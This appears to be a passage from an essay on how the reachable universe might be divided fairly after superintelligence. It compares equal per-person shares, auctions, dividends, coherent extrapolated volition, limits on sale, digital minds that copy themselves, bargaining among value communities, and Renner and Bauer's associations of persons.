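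Galaxies differ in size and distance, so equal numbers would not be equal shares. Ronald Dworkin's 1981 essay on equality of resources describes an auction that accounts for such differences. Shipwrecked people on an empty island each receive the same number of clamshells and bid for everything on it, until nobody would rather have someone else's purchases than their own. In a similar auction for galaxies, a person who wants to stay near Earth might spend everything on one nearby galaxy, while someone who cares only about quantity might buy a dozen remote ones. Existing wealth would give bidders no advantage, unlike in an auction where they bid dollars.

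People could also have equal claims without owning particular galaxies. The World Economic Forum's *Could space mining benefit everyone?* (2016) proposes an international body that would license mining in space and charge a royalty. A fund, possibly under the World Bank, would pay every adult on Earth a yearly dividend. Alaska has paid its residents equal dividends from an oil fund since 1982. Its legislature first tried to pay longer-term residents more, but the US Supreme Court struck that down. Dividends are simple, and people would find it hard to sell their whole claim at once, but they leave all decisions about the stars to whoever runs the fund.

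### Coherent extrapolated volition

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed giving everyone equal standing in one joint decision about the future. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) is about what a superintelligent AI should aim for if its makers don't trust their own values enough to build them in. Yudkowsky argued that the AI should do what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had developed further together.

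In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred chooses box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Although Fred decided on A, his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for B. The AI would extrapolate every person's volition by making this kind of correction and by predicting how their moral views would change if they had the time and knowledge to reflect.

The AI would then compare the results and act only where they agree strongly enough, which is the "coherent" part. A wish would count for less if the person is confused about it, or if the AI can't tell which of several views the person would reach. Yudkowsky also wanted stopping the AI to require less agreement than making it act.

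Every living human enters this process on the same terms. Yudkowsky's reasons included fairness and the concern that a project serving only its programmers' values would give everyone else a motive to fight over it. The strength of people's wishes also matters, so the process is not a majority vote. Yudkowsky wrote that a firm, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might block a weak and muddled one held by 60%.

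This could lead to equal shares or to something different. If people's extrapolated wishes converged on a plan for the whole universe, there would be no need to divide it. If they never converged, the AI would have little to act on, and humanity would still need a rule for dividing space.

In the online discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, one participant was dismayed that people writing about the future now rarely mention coherent extrapolated volition. Another replied that a plan for space should fit into a paragraph that an ordinary intelligent reader would recognize as fair, and that no such paragraph exists for it. People also object that the person they would become after a thousand years of thought might seem alien to them. To address this, the AI could work out what that future person would do to help the present one, and act only on answers that recur across many simulated futures. This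 makes the process less alien but even harder to explain, and few people are likely to give up a definite share of the stars for a result they cannot check.

### What AI 2040 proposes

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026 and written by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, proposes dividing space into definite shares. In its scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040, and AIs then help governments plan the settlement of space. The division appears in an epilogue and in a supplement on space governance, filed under "speculative analysis". According to Astral Codex Ten, the team kept it out of the main text because they feared auctions for galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

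Each person receives a claim on space. One reader estimates that this amounts to about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, or two galaxies. Auctions help decide who gets which galaxies, and people may sell their claims for assets on Earth. The supplement discusses a waiting period before anyone can sell, though it describes even that as somewhat paternalistic. It also discusses releasing space in stages, such as 10% now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium and so on.

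The epilogue describes a plan to set aside 10% of resources for people who behaved altruistically. If the rest were divided equally among 8 billion people, each would get 2.25 galaxies instead of 2.5. Critics doubt that anyone could measure altruism well enough for this, since a prize of 2 billion galaxies would attract many people who only appear altruistic.

Universal rights limit what owners may do and ban slavery and torture everywhere. The supplement concedes that defining these terms may require "non-trivial reflection by advanced ASI" (artificial superintelligence), for example to work out which experiences are bad for the mind that has them. According to the discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, the plan would in practice leave most such problems to the AIs, and it spells out particular solutions to make the scenario concrete.

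### Selling the claims

The epilogue accepts that wealthy people will buy up other people's galaxies, so the distribution of wealth before superintelligence will shape who permanently owns space. Those who sell will be rich by today's standards, and the epilogue treats the inequality as worth accepting for an otherwise excellent future.

Critics think it would be intolerable to let people sell their galaxies, because the sellers would give up most of the years of life that the energy in them could support. The main precedent they cite is Russia's privatization. From 1992, the government gave every citizen, including children, a voucher for shares in state companies. The vouchers had a face value of 10,000 roubles but often sold for less than $20. Few people could judge what a voucher was worth, and high inflation left many short of cash.

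The comparison somewhat overstates the harm done by vouchers. Some of the largest Russian fortunes came from the "loans for shares" auctions of 1995 and 1996, in which well-connected banks acquired oil and metals companies cheaply from the state. A ban on selling vouchers would not have prevented that. But ignorance and poverty did make people sell their vouchers too soon, and the same could happen with galaxies, whose value nobody knows.

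One proposed remedy is to make the shares inalienable, so that people cannot sell them, borrow against them or grant thousand-year leases on them. The law already treats some things this way. Americans can't sign away their future Social Security benefits, most countries forbid people to sell their organs, and nobody can legally sell themselves into slavery. The kind of AI that Forethought would put on every probe could enforce such a ban, because few buyers would pay for a galaxy if the AI guarding it refused to recognize the sale.

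A buyer could get around the ban by paying the owner to load the buyer's instructions onto a probe before launch. The owner would keep the title, but the probe would carry out the buyer's plans across the galaxy. Stopping this would mean policing what owners agree to do with their property for money.

Defenders of free sale reply that a ban also blocks trades that help both sides. Someone who wants to live near Earth and has no use for remote galaxies could not sell them. Critics answer that nearly everyone could find some use for a share, such as mining it and sending the output home. That would work for nearby galaxies, but nothing could come back from the most distant ones, so their owners could only decide what happens there. Letting people swap galaxies but not sell them would permit many useful trades without letting the rich use earthly wealth to buy more.

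The other remedy is to hand out space in stages. If someone sells the first 10% for very little and regrets it, they still have 90% of their share to come. By the next stage they will know more and probably be richer. Ord estimates that waiting a thousand years would put only one part in 5 million of the affectable universe out of reach. But people must not be able to sell the later stages in advance, or the impatient will still sell their whole share at the start.

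One critic would allocate the first 1,000 light-years now and each further shell of 1,000 light-years through a later contest or civic process. The first shell contains roughly ten million stars, or one for every 800 people. Reaching Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, would take about 2,500 rounds, most of which would allocate hardly anything. Allocating a fixed percentage in each round is more practical. Under either scheme, those who do well in the first round could use their gains to win the next, unless the rules handicap them.

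Some people doubt that sales would concentrate ownership much. One commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* argues there might not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority, because even people with little interest in space would want a high price. Some would keep their galaxies to found a world that worships them.

People with more than $1 million own about $214 trillion today. As a rough test, if they spent half of it buying galaxies from everyone else, they could offer about $13,600 per person, or buy out a tenth of the others at $136,000 each. Many would accept the lower offer, since four in ten people have less than $10,000.

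They would have less need to sell in the AI 2040 scenario, which includes a citizen's dividend. Astral Codex Ten reports that the dividend starts at $25,000 per person a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035. At the 2035 level, an offer of $13,600 would be worth about three days of income. But if the buyers' fortunes had grown a hundredfold, they could offer $1.36 million, or about ten months of income. The outcome therefore depends on whether the dividend keeps pace with the fortunes of the rich, and on how much people care about galaxies they will never see.

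A waiting period that lasts until the dividend is large would prevent the most desperate sales and leave everyone free to sell later, so it seems a better first step than a permanent ban. A waiting period wouldn't satisfy people who think no price can justify giving up most of one's possible lifespan.

### Dogmatic settlers

If everyone gets an equal share, people with rigid or cruel ideals get one too. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* writes that about a quarter of the world is Muslim and that many other people are religious fundamentalists or secular fanatics, and does not want to give them large parts of the universe. This is a poor way to count people with such ideals, because belonging to a religion is weak evidence of whether someone would impose it on a galaxy. But some people certainly would, and even if they were only 5% of humanity, they would receive a billion galaxies.

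Another commenter replies that the obvious alternative is an all-out struggle over whose ideas will prevail, with no guarantee that the winner would be any better. People used to fight wars over religion, and agreeing to tolerate each other has worked better than most other settlements. Dividing the future also limits the damage. If 5% of people want something terrible, they control 5% of space, but if everyone fights over the whole, they might control all of it.

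The bans on slavery and torture would rule out the worst societies. The first commenter thinks this is far from enough, because a galaxy of obedient, stunted lives would break neither ban and would still waste nearly all its potential. A right to leave might help. It would work between neighbouring stars, but a child born in a galaxy five billion light-years away could not reach anywhere outside it in a normal lifetime. A rule against brainwashing would be more useful, but hard to define in a way that still let parents raise their children in a faith.

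Defenders also expect dogmas to fade. One defender would be surprised if settlers kept the same beliefs for more than a few hundred years, or a couple of thousand at most. A critic replies that AI could stop this drift. Once believers can tell an AI assistant to keep them faithful, some will do so, and others will copy them to prove their loyalty. The defender expects this to be rare because it takes an unusual mix of orthodoxy and long-range planning, but the critic points out that copying others requires no planning.

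The critic seems right, since religious communities already adopt new technology to make members follow their rules. A rule proposed in the same discussion would let people make permanent commitments only if they understand what they are giving up. This would at least protect the first generation, but their children would need stronger protection.

### Too many owners

Goldstein and Salib object that scattered ownership lets individuals hold out for a high price. This objection matters most if spacecraft cannot travel very far. If spacecraft can travel at close to the speed of light, there would be 2.5 galaxies per person, which is ample for almost any project, and few owners would need a neighbour's consent. If they are limited to a tenth of the speed of light, 400 people would have to share each galaxy.

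If only the Milky Way were available, everyone would get about 12 stars. Suppose a project needs 1,000 neighbouring stars, which belong to 80 people. If each agrees with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, the chance that all of them agree is

0.95⁸⁰ ≈ 1.7%.

If 80 people must all agree, and each is independently 99% likely to do so, the chance that they all agree is only 45%. Michael Heller's *The Tragedy of the Anticommons* (1998) describes how many shops in Moscow stood empty after the fall of communism while traders sold goods from kiosks on the pavement outside. Several agencies and groups each had rights over a shop, and any one of them could block its use.

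The usual reply is that people could pool their stars in a common company or trust and each receive a share of the whole. Oil provides a precedent, because a single reservoir often lies beneath many owners' land. In many American states, once a large enough majority agrees to run the field as one unit, the rest must join and accept a proportional share of the output. People could adopt the same rule before dividing the stars, so that nobody could hold out afterwards.

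Pooling brings back the problem of who controls the pool. In the early 1990s, the Czech government gave citizens privatization vouchers, which most people entrusted to investment funds. One group of funds, run by the businessman Viktor Kožený, attracted hundreds of thousands of people by promising to repay ten times what a book of vouchers had cost. Managers at various funds later stripped out the assets, and a Czech court convicted Kožený of fraud in his absence. Pooling had avoided fragmented ownership, but many Czechs still lost their money. People who pool their stars would therefore need a right to withdraw them, at least until the probes leave.

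### Children and people not yet born

The World Economic Forum's proposal pays a dividend only to adults. About 30% of the world's people are under 18, so excluding them from a division of galaxies would raise each adult's share from 2.5 galaxies to about 3.6. Niger, where more than half the people are children, would then get about 1.6 galaxies per inhabitant, while Japan would get around 3. Counting children avoids this disparity, but their parents or a trustee must then look after their claims. At the very least, nobody should be able to sell a child's galaxies.

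If shares go only to people alive on a fixed date, anyone born later will own nothing unless someone gives or leaves them a share. Around 130 million babies are born every year. In Steiner's theory, the property of the dead becomes common again, so there is always something for newcomers. But if AI cures ageing, as AI 2040 hopes, few people will die and little property will return to the common pool.

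Dividing everything again as the population changes would treat later people equally, but each share would shrink as the population grew. At 1% growth a year, the population would be about 21,000 times larger after a thousand years, and each person would have around 12 million stars instead of 250 billion. That is still plenty for almost any purpose, but nobody could plan a project lasting millions of years using stars that might pass to someone else. Reserving part of space for future people would be less disruptive, though present people would have to guess how many of them there will be.

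### Digital minds that copy themselves

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) examines what happens when minds that run on computers have moral claims of their own. One problem is that they could multiply enormously faster than humans. Suppose that a single digital mind counts as a person, that it and all its copies duplicate themselves once a day, and that every copy receives an equal share:

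| Day | Digital copies | Share of space held by copies | Galaxies per human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Almost nothing | 2.5 |
| 20 | 1 million | 0.01% | 2.5 |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 12% | 2.2 |
| 33 | 8.6 billion | 52% | 1.2 |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 99.3% | 0.02 |

Humans keep almost all of their share for nearly a month, then lose almost all of it to copies over the next ten days. A shortage of computers would slow the copying, but the reward for it would be large. Even at Kwa's lowest price of $250 per galaxy, an equal share is worth $625, so making a copy would be profitable if running it through census day cost less than that. Copying is a form of splitting, so dividing by headcount withstands splitting only if people cannot be copied.

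A fixed census date removes the incentive to make copies after the count. If negotiators announce the date in advance, though, everyone who can make copies will rush to do so before it. They could avoid the rush by choosing a date that has already passed. But any fixed date excludes every digital mind created after it, however different from those counted, and every human born after it.

The second remedy is to give each lineage one share, which an original and all its copies divide among themselves. Copying then takes nothing from anyone outside the lineage. After 40 days, each copy in the example would have about a quarter of a star. This is fair if the copies are still much alike and can pool their shares. It is much harder to defend after a thousand years, when the copies may have become as different as any two humans.

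It also requires someone to decide where a lineage begins. Slightly altered copies would have an incentive to claim to be new people. Two AI systems from different companies may have learned from nearly the same text, which could make it unclear whether they are separate lineages. Millions of running copies of one AI model might count as one person or as millions. A strict test would deny shares to distinct minds, but a loose one would encourage copying again.

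The third remedy is to limit reproduction. A flat ban would require surveillance of every powerful computer, and extending it to humans would require the kind of coercion China used to enforce its one-child policy. A gentler rule would require creators to endow each new mind from their own share. If the minimum were one star, a person with 2.5 galaxies could create about 250 billion minds without taking anything from others. But people who had sold or lost their share would have no right to create digital minds, or to have children if the rule also covered human births. The rule would still be hard to enforce, since someone could run unregistered minds in secret.

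Endowments combined with a past census date look like the best of these options for minds that arrive later, because every new mind starts with something and nobody gains by making more of them. Someone would still have to decide who goes on the first list, and nobody knows which AI systems, if any, have experiences that matter morally. If the test is what a system says about itself, companies can train their systems to pass it.

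Shulman and Bostrom add that some digital minds might get far more well-being out of the same resources than any human can, which could give them a claim to more than an equal share. But they also observe that if such minds received 99.99% of all resources and humans the remaining 0.01%, the digital minds would lose almost nothing and humans could still be immensely rich. That 0.01% is 2 million galaxies, or about 25 million stars for every person alive today. This compromise is much more attractive to people who want a good life than to people who want to decide what happens to the universe.

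Salib and Goldstein argued in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that AIs should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue. An AI with those rights could earn money and buy galaxies even if the original division gave it none. Copying the AI would not create new claims, because the copies would have only what the original owned. But if AIs earned most of the world's income, they could eventually buy most of the tradable claims, just as rich humans could.

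Voting is harder to separate from headcount. If each digital mind has a vote, whoever can make the most copies can win elections, as Shulman and Bostrom warn. Any plan that leaves later stages of the division to a democratic process therefore has to settle which AIs may vote before the first vote is held. Otherwise, although a fixed census date would protect the 10% of space handed out at the start, a voting majority made up of copies could take the other 90%.

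### Whom equal shares favour

People with little wealth gain most. The 82% of people who have less than $100,000 would hold 82% of space, compared with 13% if shares followed private wealth. Populous countries also gain, whatever their power or contribution to AI.

Those who already hold power could end up with some of these claims. The rich would gain most if people could sell immediately, before most sellers had any idea what a galaxy might be worth. Rulers could take their citizens' claims or tax them heavily, even if private sales were banned, and most of the world's people live in autocracies. The agreement would have to let people hold their claims outside their government's reach, perhaps by having the AI on each probe recognize only the named owner.

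The cutoff date also favours whoever is numerous at the time. The UN expects Africa's share of the world's population to rise from about 19% in 2025 to about 37% in 2100. A census now would give Africans roughly 3.8 billion galaxies, and one in 2100 would give them 7.5 billion. Europe's share would shrink from 9% to 6% over the same period, so European governments would have good reason to call for an early count.

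## Communities of shared values as the parties

If distant galaxies were divided equally among people, hardly any owner would ever visit theirs. Owners could only decide what their galaxies would contain. Disagreements about distant space are therefore mostly about values, so some writers treat the values themselves as the parties to the bargain, regardless of who holds them.

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik imagines supporters of two ideologies racing to build the first AI that could take over the future. Deep ecologists want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to end that suffering, even if most wildlife habitats disappear. Each side values complete victory at 100 and defeat at 0. If they are equally strong, each has an even chance of winning, so the expected value of fighting is 50 for each.

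The ecologists and the welfarists can both do better because they care most about different animals. The ecologists mainly want to preserve the variety of species and the large, majestic animals. The welfarists could offer to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with insects that the large animals don't need, and to add robots or simulated wildlife that cannot suffer. Tomasik supposes this would be worth 60 to each side.

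If the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning, fighting is worth 80 to them and 20 to the welfarists. For illustration, Tomasik assumes that the best available compromises lie on the curve

ecologists' score = 100 − (welfarists' score)² ÷ 100.

The symmetric Nash solution then gives the ecologists about 88 and the welfarists about 34, gains of 8 and 14. Because each side measures value on its own scale, the larger gain doesn't mean the welfarists got the better deal. Tomasik considers it unfortunate but unavoidable that the stronger side gets more of what it wants.

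If equally strong ecologists and welfarists each took half of space and ran it their own way, both would score 50, assuming that scores rise in proportion to territory. Both would score higher by combining their plans in the same places. Tomasik suggests that the parties could agree on one compromise design and send it everywhere, so that nobody could cheat by settling more than their share.

Some values leave less room for a deal. Someone who thinks doubling the size of a happy brain quadruples its value would rather gamble on getting all the matter in the universe than accept half of it. People also tend to become more stubborn when offered money to give up something sacred, though Tomasik notes they will sometimes exchange one sacred value for another.

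### Counting members or counting views

The ecologists in this example could be a billion people or a dozen, because only their chance of winning matters. Negotiators who wanted fairer weights would have to decide whether to count people or views. A value community is a group of people, so its natural weight is its membership. A value system is the view itself, which could count once however many people hold it, or be weighted by how likely it is to be correct.

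If 4 billion people hold one view of the future and 4,000 hold another, weighting by membership gives the first view a share a million times as large as the second's, while counting each view once gives them half each.

One argument for giving each view an equal share, however many people hold it, is that popularity is weak evidence of moral truth. Opponents of slavery were once a small minority. But it is hard to decide what counts as one view. Tomasik compares value systems to individuals in an economy and points out that egoists all have different goals, since each wants a future full of simulations of himself or herself. If there were a billion egoists and ten shared philosophies, giving every goal an equal share would leave the philosophies with a hundred-millionth of the future between them, while counting egoism as a single view would leave them with ten elevenths.

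### A parliament inside one head

The most developed models of bargaining between value systems concern a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) build on Nick Bostrom's idea that this person could imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true.

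In their example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She gives 40% credence to the view that only human welfare matters, 30% to a view that includes vertebrates, 10% to one that includes all animals, and 20% to a flat ban on eating pork. In a parliament of 100 delegates, these views therefore get 40, 30, 10 and 20 delegates respectively. The delegates bargain and then vote, and each dish's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Even the largest group has reason to make concessions to smaller ones, since any dish with votes might win.

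Newberry and Ord think Kira's parliament would probably choose the curry because no delegate strongly objects to it, even though views with only 30% of her credence permit it, compared with 50% for the linguine. The delegates believe a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes actually wins. This avoids the risk that a lottery picks something nearly everyone hates.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the parliament with a weighted Nash solution. The person chooses the option that maximizes

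(*u*₁ − *d*₁)^*p*₁ × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)^*p*₂ × …,

where *u* is how good the option is according to a theory, *d* is how good the disagreement point is according to the same theory, and *p* is the person's credence in that theory. This rule favours compromise. Suppose one option scores 1 on the first theory and 0 on the second, another does the reverse, and a third scores 0.7 on both. If the disagreement point is 0 on both, the rule picks the third option at any credence between 30% and 70%.

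The result also depends on how many choices the theories bargain over at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give a million dollars either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help local homeless people. She is evenly split between a theory that gives most weight to where the money goes and one that gives most weight to not killing. If she treats the choices separately, under the rule she flips a coin for each, and the average score in their example is 0 on both theories. If she treats them as a package, she can refuse to kill and give the money to reduce extinction risk, which scores 9 out of 10 on both.

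Newberry and Ord find that a parliament does better when it can trade votes across many decisions. For value communities, this is an argument for negotiating over all of space together, including the rules that will apply there, although the largest deals may be too complicated to work out.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that at least one version of a simpler method, which averages the theories' scores weighted by credence in each theory, is better for an individual. That method requires a common scale for the theories' scores, and rival communities would have trouble agreeing on one.

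### When real groups bargain

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt model one person's moral uncertainty as bargaining between moral theories. Nothing would actually happen if the theories failed to agree, so they have to choose a disagreement point, such as the worst available outcome for each theory. If real groups failed to agree, the result could be a race or a war. Without a deal, people who hold a view popular among the poor might get almost nothing, while a few heads of AI companies who share a view could still do well.

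People could also dispute the weights. Kira has no reason to exaggerate her own credences, but a church or movement would have a strong incentive to exaggerate its membership. Nobody has the authority to set credences for humanity. Averaging everyone's credences could solve this, but it amounts to weighting communities by membership while letting each person split their membership between several.

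Real delegates could also bluff or walk out, and they would soon notice if the promised lottery never took place. The parliament is therefore more useful as a way to think about fair weights than as a procedure for groups to follow.

In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023), the parties are agents in parts of the universe too far apart to communicate. Each agent treats its own choice as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will choose, so its decision to cooperate is evidence that they are cooperating too. The model groups agents into types by their values and circumstances, and does not otherwise distinguish between them.

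A type's weight in this model depends on how common agents believe it is. If an agent thinks that 80% of the others share its type and 20% belong to another, a compromise is worth joining only if it gains at least four times as much from each agent of the other type as it loses from each concession by an agent of its own type. Agents who think that everyone shares their type have nobody to trade with. Inventing a near-copy of a type doesn't increase its weight, because the probabilities still have to add up to 100%. Treutlein also shows that a Nash compromise among everyone can be unstable, since some players may do better by making a separate deal.

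### One tradition, three creeds

Simple counting, which gives each value system an equal share, lets a tradition gain by splitting. Suppose that 100 value systems get 1% each, and one tradition then registers as three similar creeds. There are now 102 parties, and the three creeds together hold 2.94%, so the tradition has almost tripled its share without gaining any believers. With more parties at the start, the increase would be even closer to a full tripling.

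The same tactic works in Tomasik's example, where nobody divides territory. Suppose the stronger side registers as three identical ecologist parties, which all care about the same outcome and each have a fallback of 80. The Nash solution moves from about 89 for the ecologists and 33 for the welfarists (which Tomasik rounds further) to about 92 and 28. Kalai's replication result implies that the copies act as extra weight for the ecologists.

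Voting theorists have studied a similar problem. When the economist Nicolaus Tideman was twelve, he ran for class treasurer against a girl named Michelle and nominated her best friend as well. He won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and the friend's 11. *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (Tideman 1987) defines candidates as clones if no voter ranks an outsider between them or level with any of them. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing one clone never changes whether some member of the group wins, or which outsider wins.

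This is useful as a principle but does not provide a way to divide space, because Tideman's rules choose one winner from a ranked list. Splitting also hurt Michelle's side, whereas it would help a tradition if every party counted equally. For shares, the corresponding principle is that registering a copy of a party should leave everyone else's share unchanged. Weighting by membership passes this test, since splitting one creed into three adds no believers. So does Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's formula, which treats two copies of a theory with credences of 10% and 20% exactly like one theory with a credence of 30%.

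Negotiators who still want to count views need a way to recognize near-identical copies. In *Independence of Approximate Clones*, Delemazure (2026) points out that perfect clones are unlikely in any large election, because some voters always have unusual preferences. With four or more candidates, none of the well-known clone-proof rules Delemazure examines is reliably proof against near-clones. In real votes, though, the closer two candidates were to being clones, the less likely removing one of them was to change the result.

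*Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026) offers a rule that handles degrees of similarity. It was designed for social media, where a campaign can post thousands of rewordings of one claim. The rule measures the distance between items, groups those that have exactly the same neighbours within a chosen threshold, and gives each group an equal share to divide among its members. It then averages the results over many thresholds.

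Applied to creeds, suppose that three variants of one tradition are 0.1 apart, two unrelated creeds are 1 away from everything else, and the thresholds run evenly from 0 to 0.5. Below 0.1, the rule sees five separate creeds and gives the tradition 60%. Above 0.1, it sees three groups and gives the tradition a third. The average is

0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 33.3% ≈ 38.7%.

Simple counting would give the tradition 60%. Even if it registered a million variants, all within 0.1 of each other, it would get less than 47%.

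It is difficult to agree on the distances between communities. Berriaud and colleagues leave the choice of measure open but say it should be transparent and agreed. Two sects that look almost identical to an outsider may regard each other as worse than unbelievers, so asking members how similar they are would give misleading answers. Members of every tradition would also want to count their own branches as distinct and their rivals' branches as copies. The number of members is a much safer basis for shares, although it gives little to a correct view that few people hold yet.

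### When communities and persons get the same result

In the 100-person world, the three value communities have 50, 40 and 10 members, so weighting them by membership gives them 50%, 40% and 10% of space. Making every person a party instead changes only who signs, not the division between the three views, if everyone belongs to exactly one community and devotes their whole 1% to its aims.

Most people would want some of their share for themselves. If the largest community held half of all claims and each member spent nine tenths of theirs on private plans, its shared aims would get 5% of space instead of 50%. The economics of public goods suggests that the members might all prefer an outcome in which everyone gave more to the shared aims, though some would see the private spending as people getting what they want.

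### Moral public goods

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) uses the term "moral public good" for something many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as the end of factory farming. Everyone who wants it benefits once it exists, whether or not they paid for it.

Suppose that a million people own a galaxy each. An owner can fill it with simulations of herself, which nobody else values, or with happy civilizations, which everybody values a little. She values a galaxy of simulations at 1 and a galaxy of happy civilizations, wherever it is, at 0.001. Her total depends on what she and the others do:

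| | The others fill their galaxies with themselves | The others fund happy civilizations |
|---|---|---|
| She fills hers with herself | 1 | 1,000.999 |
| She funds happy civilizations | 0.001 | 1,000 |

Whatever the others do, she gets 0.999 more by keeping her galaxy for herself. Everyone else is in the same position, so they all end up with 1 when they could have had 1,000.

A voluntary contract might solve this by taking effect only if enough people sign. But if everyone has to sign, a single refusal ends the deal, and if fewer signatures are enough, people will hope that others sign instead. Forethought models 1,000 people who each value a dollar spent on the shared good at one cent. Each signer pays a dollar, but only if at least 900 people sign. With 900 signers, the shared good is worth $9 to each person, so signers gain $8 and everyone else gains $9. In the equilibrium Forethought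 calculates, each person signs with a probability of about 89.5%, and the contract succeeds only about a third of the time.

Larger gains make the contract more likely to succeed, but they may have to be enormous. Among 100 million people who value each dollar spent on the shared good at a tenth of a cent, the contract succeeds 99% of the time. If they value it at a thousandth of a cent, the contract almost never succeeds, although success would be worth $900 to each signer for a payment of one dollar. People could also use future technology to stop caring about the good, to avoid being asked to pay for it.

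Forethought favours spreading power widely and keeping governments that can tax people to fund what they vote for. It admits that governments also make people pay for things they don't value and may give nothing to a minority's causes. It would prefer a system in which any group of people could fund whatever they all care about.

If value communities held shares in their own right, each community would receive its galaxies before any member could keep them for private use, and its council could spend them all on the shared aim. This is the best argument for making communities the parties instead of individuals.

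The argument has a loophole, because people could found a community whose only creed is that members should get their shares back to use as they like. When registering, everyone would then face the old choice between keeping their share and giving it to a common purpose, and many would keep theirs while hoping that others gave. To prevent this, the agreement would have to require communities to spend their shares on common purposes. Italy does something similar with 0.8% of its income tax, which taxpayers can direct to the state or to a recognized religious body but cannot keep.

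Communities may also fund narrower goods than humanity as a whole would. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives the example of a nationalist who values benefits to the nation 1% as much as private simulations, and a universally valued good 0.01% as much. If the nationalist pools resources with a billion fellow nationalists, contributing to the national good is worth 10 million times as much to them as spending on private simulations (a billion times 0.01). Pooling with all 10 billion people to fund the universal good is worth only 1 million times as much. If national movements and churches hold the shares, they will probably serve their own members' causes first.

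The gains also depend on what people want. Many people today seem to give a fixed fraction of their resources to good causes, regardless of how much good each dollar does, and such people would not give more if others joined in. A deal is possible and useful only when a group's members share some aims but disagree about others.

### Several allegiances

Few people hold only one set of values. A Catholic may also be an environmentalist, and may care about both more than about her country. If she counts as a full member of every group she joins, people who join many groups gain at the expense of everyone else.

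In the 100-person world, suppose that 20 members of the largest community also join the smallest one. Counting them fully in both gives memberships of 50, 40 and 30, so the shares become 41.7%, 33.3% and 25%. The community of 40 loses a sixth of its share although nothing about it has changed. If each of those 20 people counts as half a member in each of their two communities, the shares are 40%, 40% and 20%, and only the shares of those two communities change.

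Divided membership is clearly better than double counting. It resembles a version of internal bargaining in Plant (2022), *Wheeling and dealing*, that gives each moral theory a share of a person's resources proportional to her credence in it. Someone with 60% credence in one view and 40% in another could assign 1.5 of her 2.5 galaxies to the first and 1 to the second. Forcing people to choose one group would be simpler, but it would make many of them misstate their values.

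### Dissenters and the leaders who sign

Suppose 15 of the 50 people in the largest community disagree with its leaders about what the future should contain. The leaders control 50% of space, including 15% that they will use against the dissenters' wishes. If individuals were the parties, the dissenters would control that 15% themselves.

Leaders and members of a value community often disagree. Most American Catholics tell pollsters that their church should permit contraception, which it has consistently refused to do. Leaders also have reasons to play down dissent, since a united community can bargain harder and a larger one gets more galaxies. Making leaders the signatories would give them more power over their members, who could get a say over space only through them.

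The usual remedy for dissenters is a right to leave, but it helps them little if the community keeps all the property. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), the Supreme Court of Canada denied a share of a Hutterite colony's assets to men the colony had expelled after they joined another church. They had lived and worked in the colony, which held all property in common. A dissenter who leaves a community that owns a billion galaxies could also leave with nothing.

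Letting people take their share with them when they leave a community would protect dissenters, but it would bring back free riding if they could then keep the share for private use. A workable compromise is to let them move their share only to another community, existing or new. This would work best before the probes leave, and it would do little for children, who don't choose the community they grow up in.

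### Renner and Bauer's associations of persons

Around 1900, the Austrian socialists Karl Renner and Otto Bauer designed institutions for a similar problem. The Habsburg Empire contained about a dozen nationalities, often living in the same towns, so any territorial division would have left many people in the minority. In *State and Nation* (1899), Renner proposed to organize nations as associations of people, much as Catholics, Protestants and Jews could live on the same street under different religious authorities. Bauer developed the idea in *The Question of Nationalities and Social Democracy* (1907).

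In this scheme, which political scientists now call non-territorial autonomy, each adult declares a nationality and enters its register. The members elect a council, which runs their schools and cultural institutions and can tax members to fund them. The common state keeps control of matters that affect everyone, such as defence and economic policy.

A version for space could work as follows:

1. Each person registers with one community or divides a single claim among several, and a community receives 2.5 galaxies for each full member.
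2. Members elect the council that signs for the community and decides what its galaxies will contain.
3. A common authority keeps the registers and enforces the rules that apply everywhere, such as bans on slavery and torture.
4. A person who changes community takes their share of its unsettled galaxies to the new one.

Under these rules, a community of 10 million people would receive 25 million galaxies. If a million members left before settlement began, they would take 2.5 million galaxies with them, which would give the council a strong reason to listen to dissenters. Letting people who join no community keep their galaxies would encourage free riding, but giving those galaxies to a common fund would force everyone to support some cause.

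Governments have tried parts of the design. Under a compromise reached in 1905, the Austrian province of Moravia put voters on separate Czech and German registers and reserved 73 seats in its assembly for Czechs and 40 for Germans. Elections no longer pitted the two nations against each other, but families who spoke both languages had to register as Czech or German. In disputes over schooling, officials sometimes overruled what parents had declared. A register of values would invite similar disputes, which would be harder to resolve because beliefs are less visible than language.

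Estonia came closer to Renner's model in 1925, when it allowed minorities of at least 3,000 people to set up elected cultural councils that could tax their members. The Germans set one up that year, and the Jews, who numbered fewer than 5,000, did so in 1926. The Russians were by far the largest minority but never formed a council, partly because many of them lived in districts where they already ran the local government. The German council closed after almost all of Estonia's Germans left in a resettlement that began in October 1939. The Jewish council lasted until Estonia lost its independence in 1940. Like these councils, communities in space would depend on a common authority that they could not easily replace.

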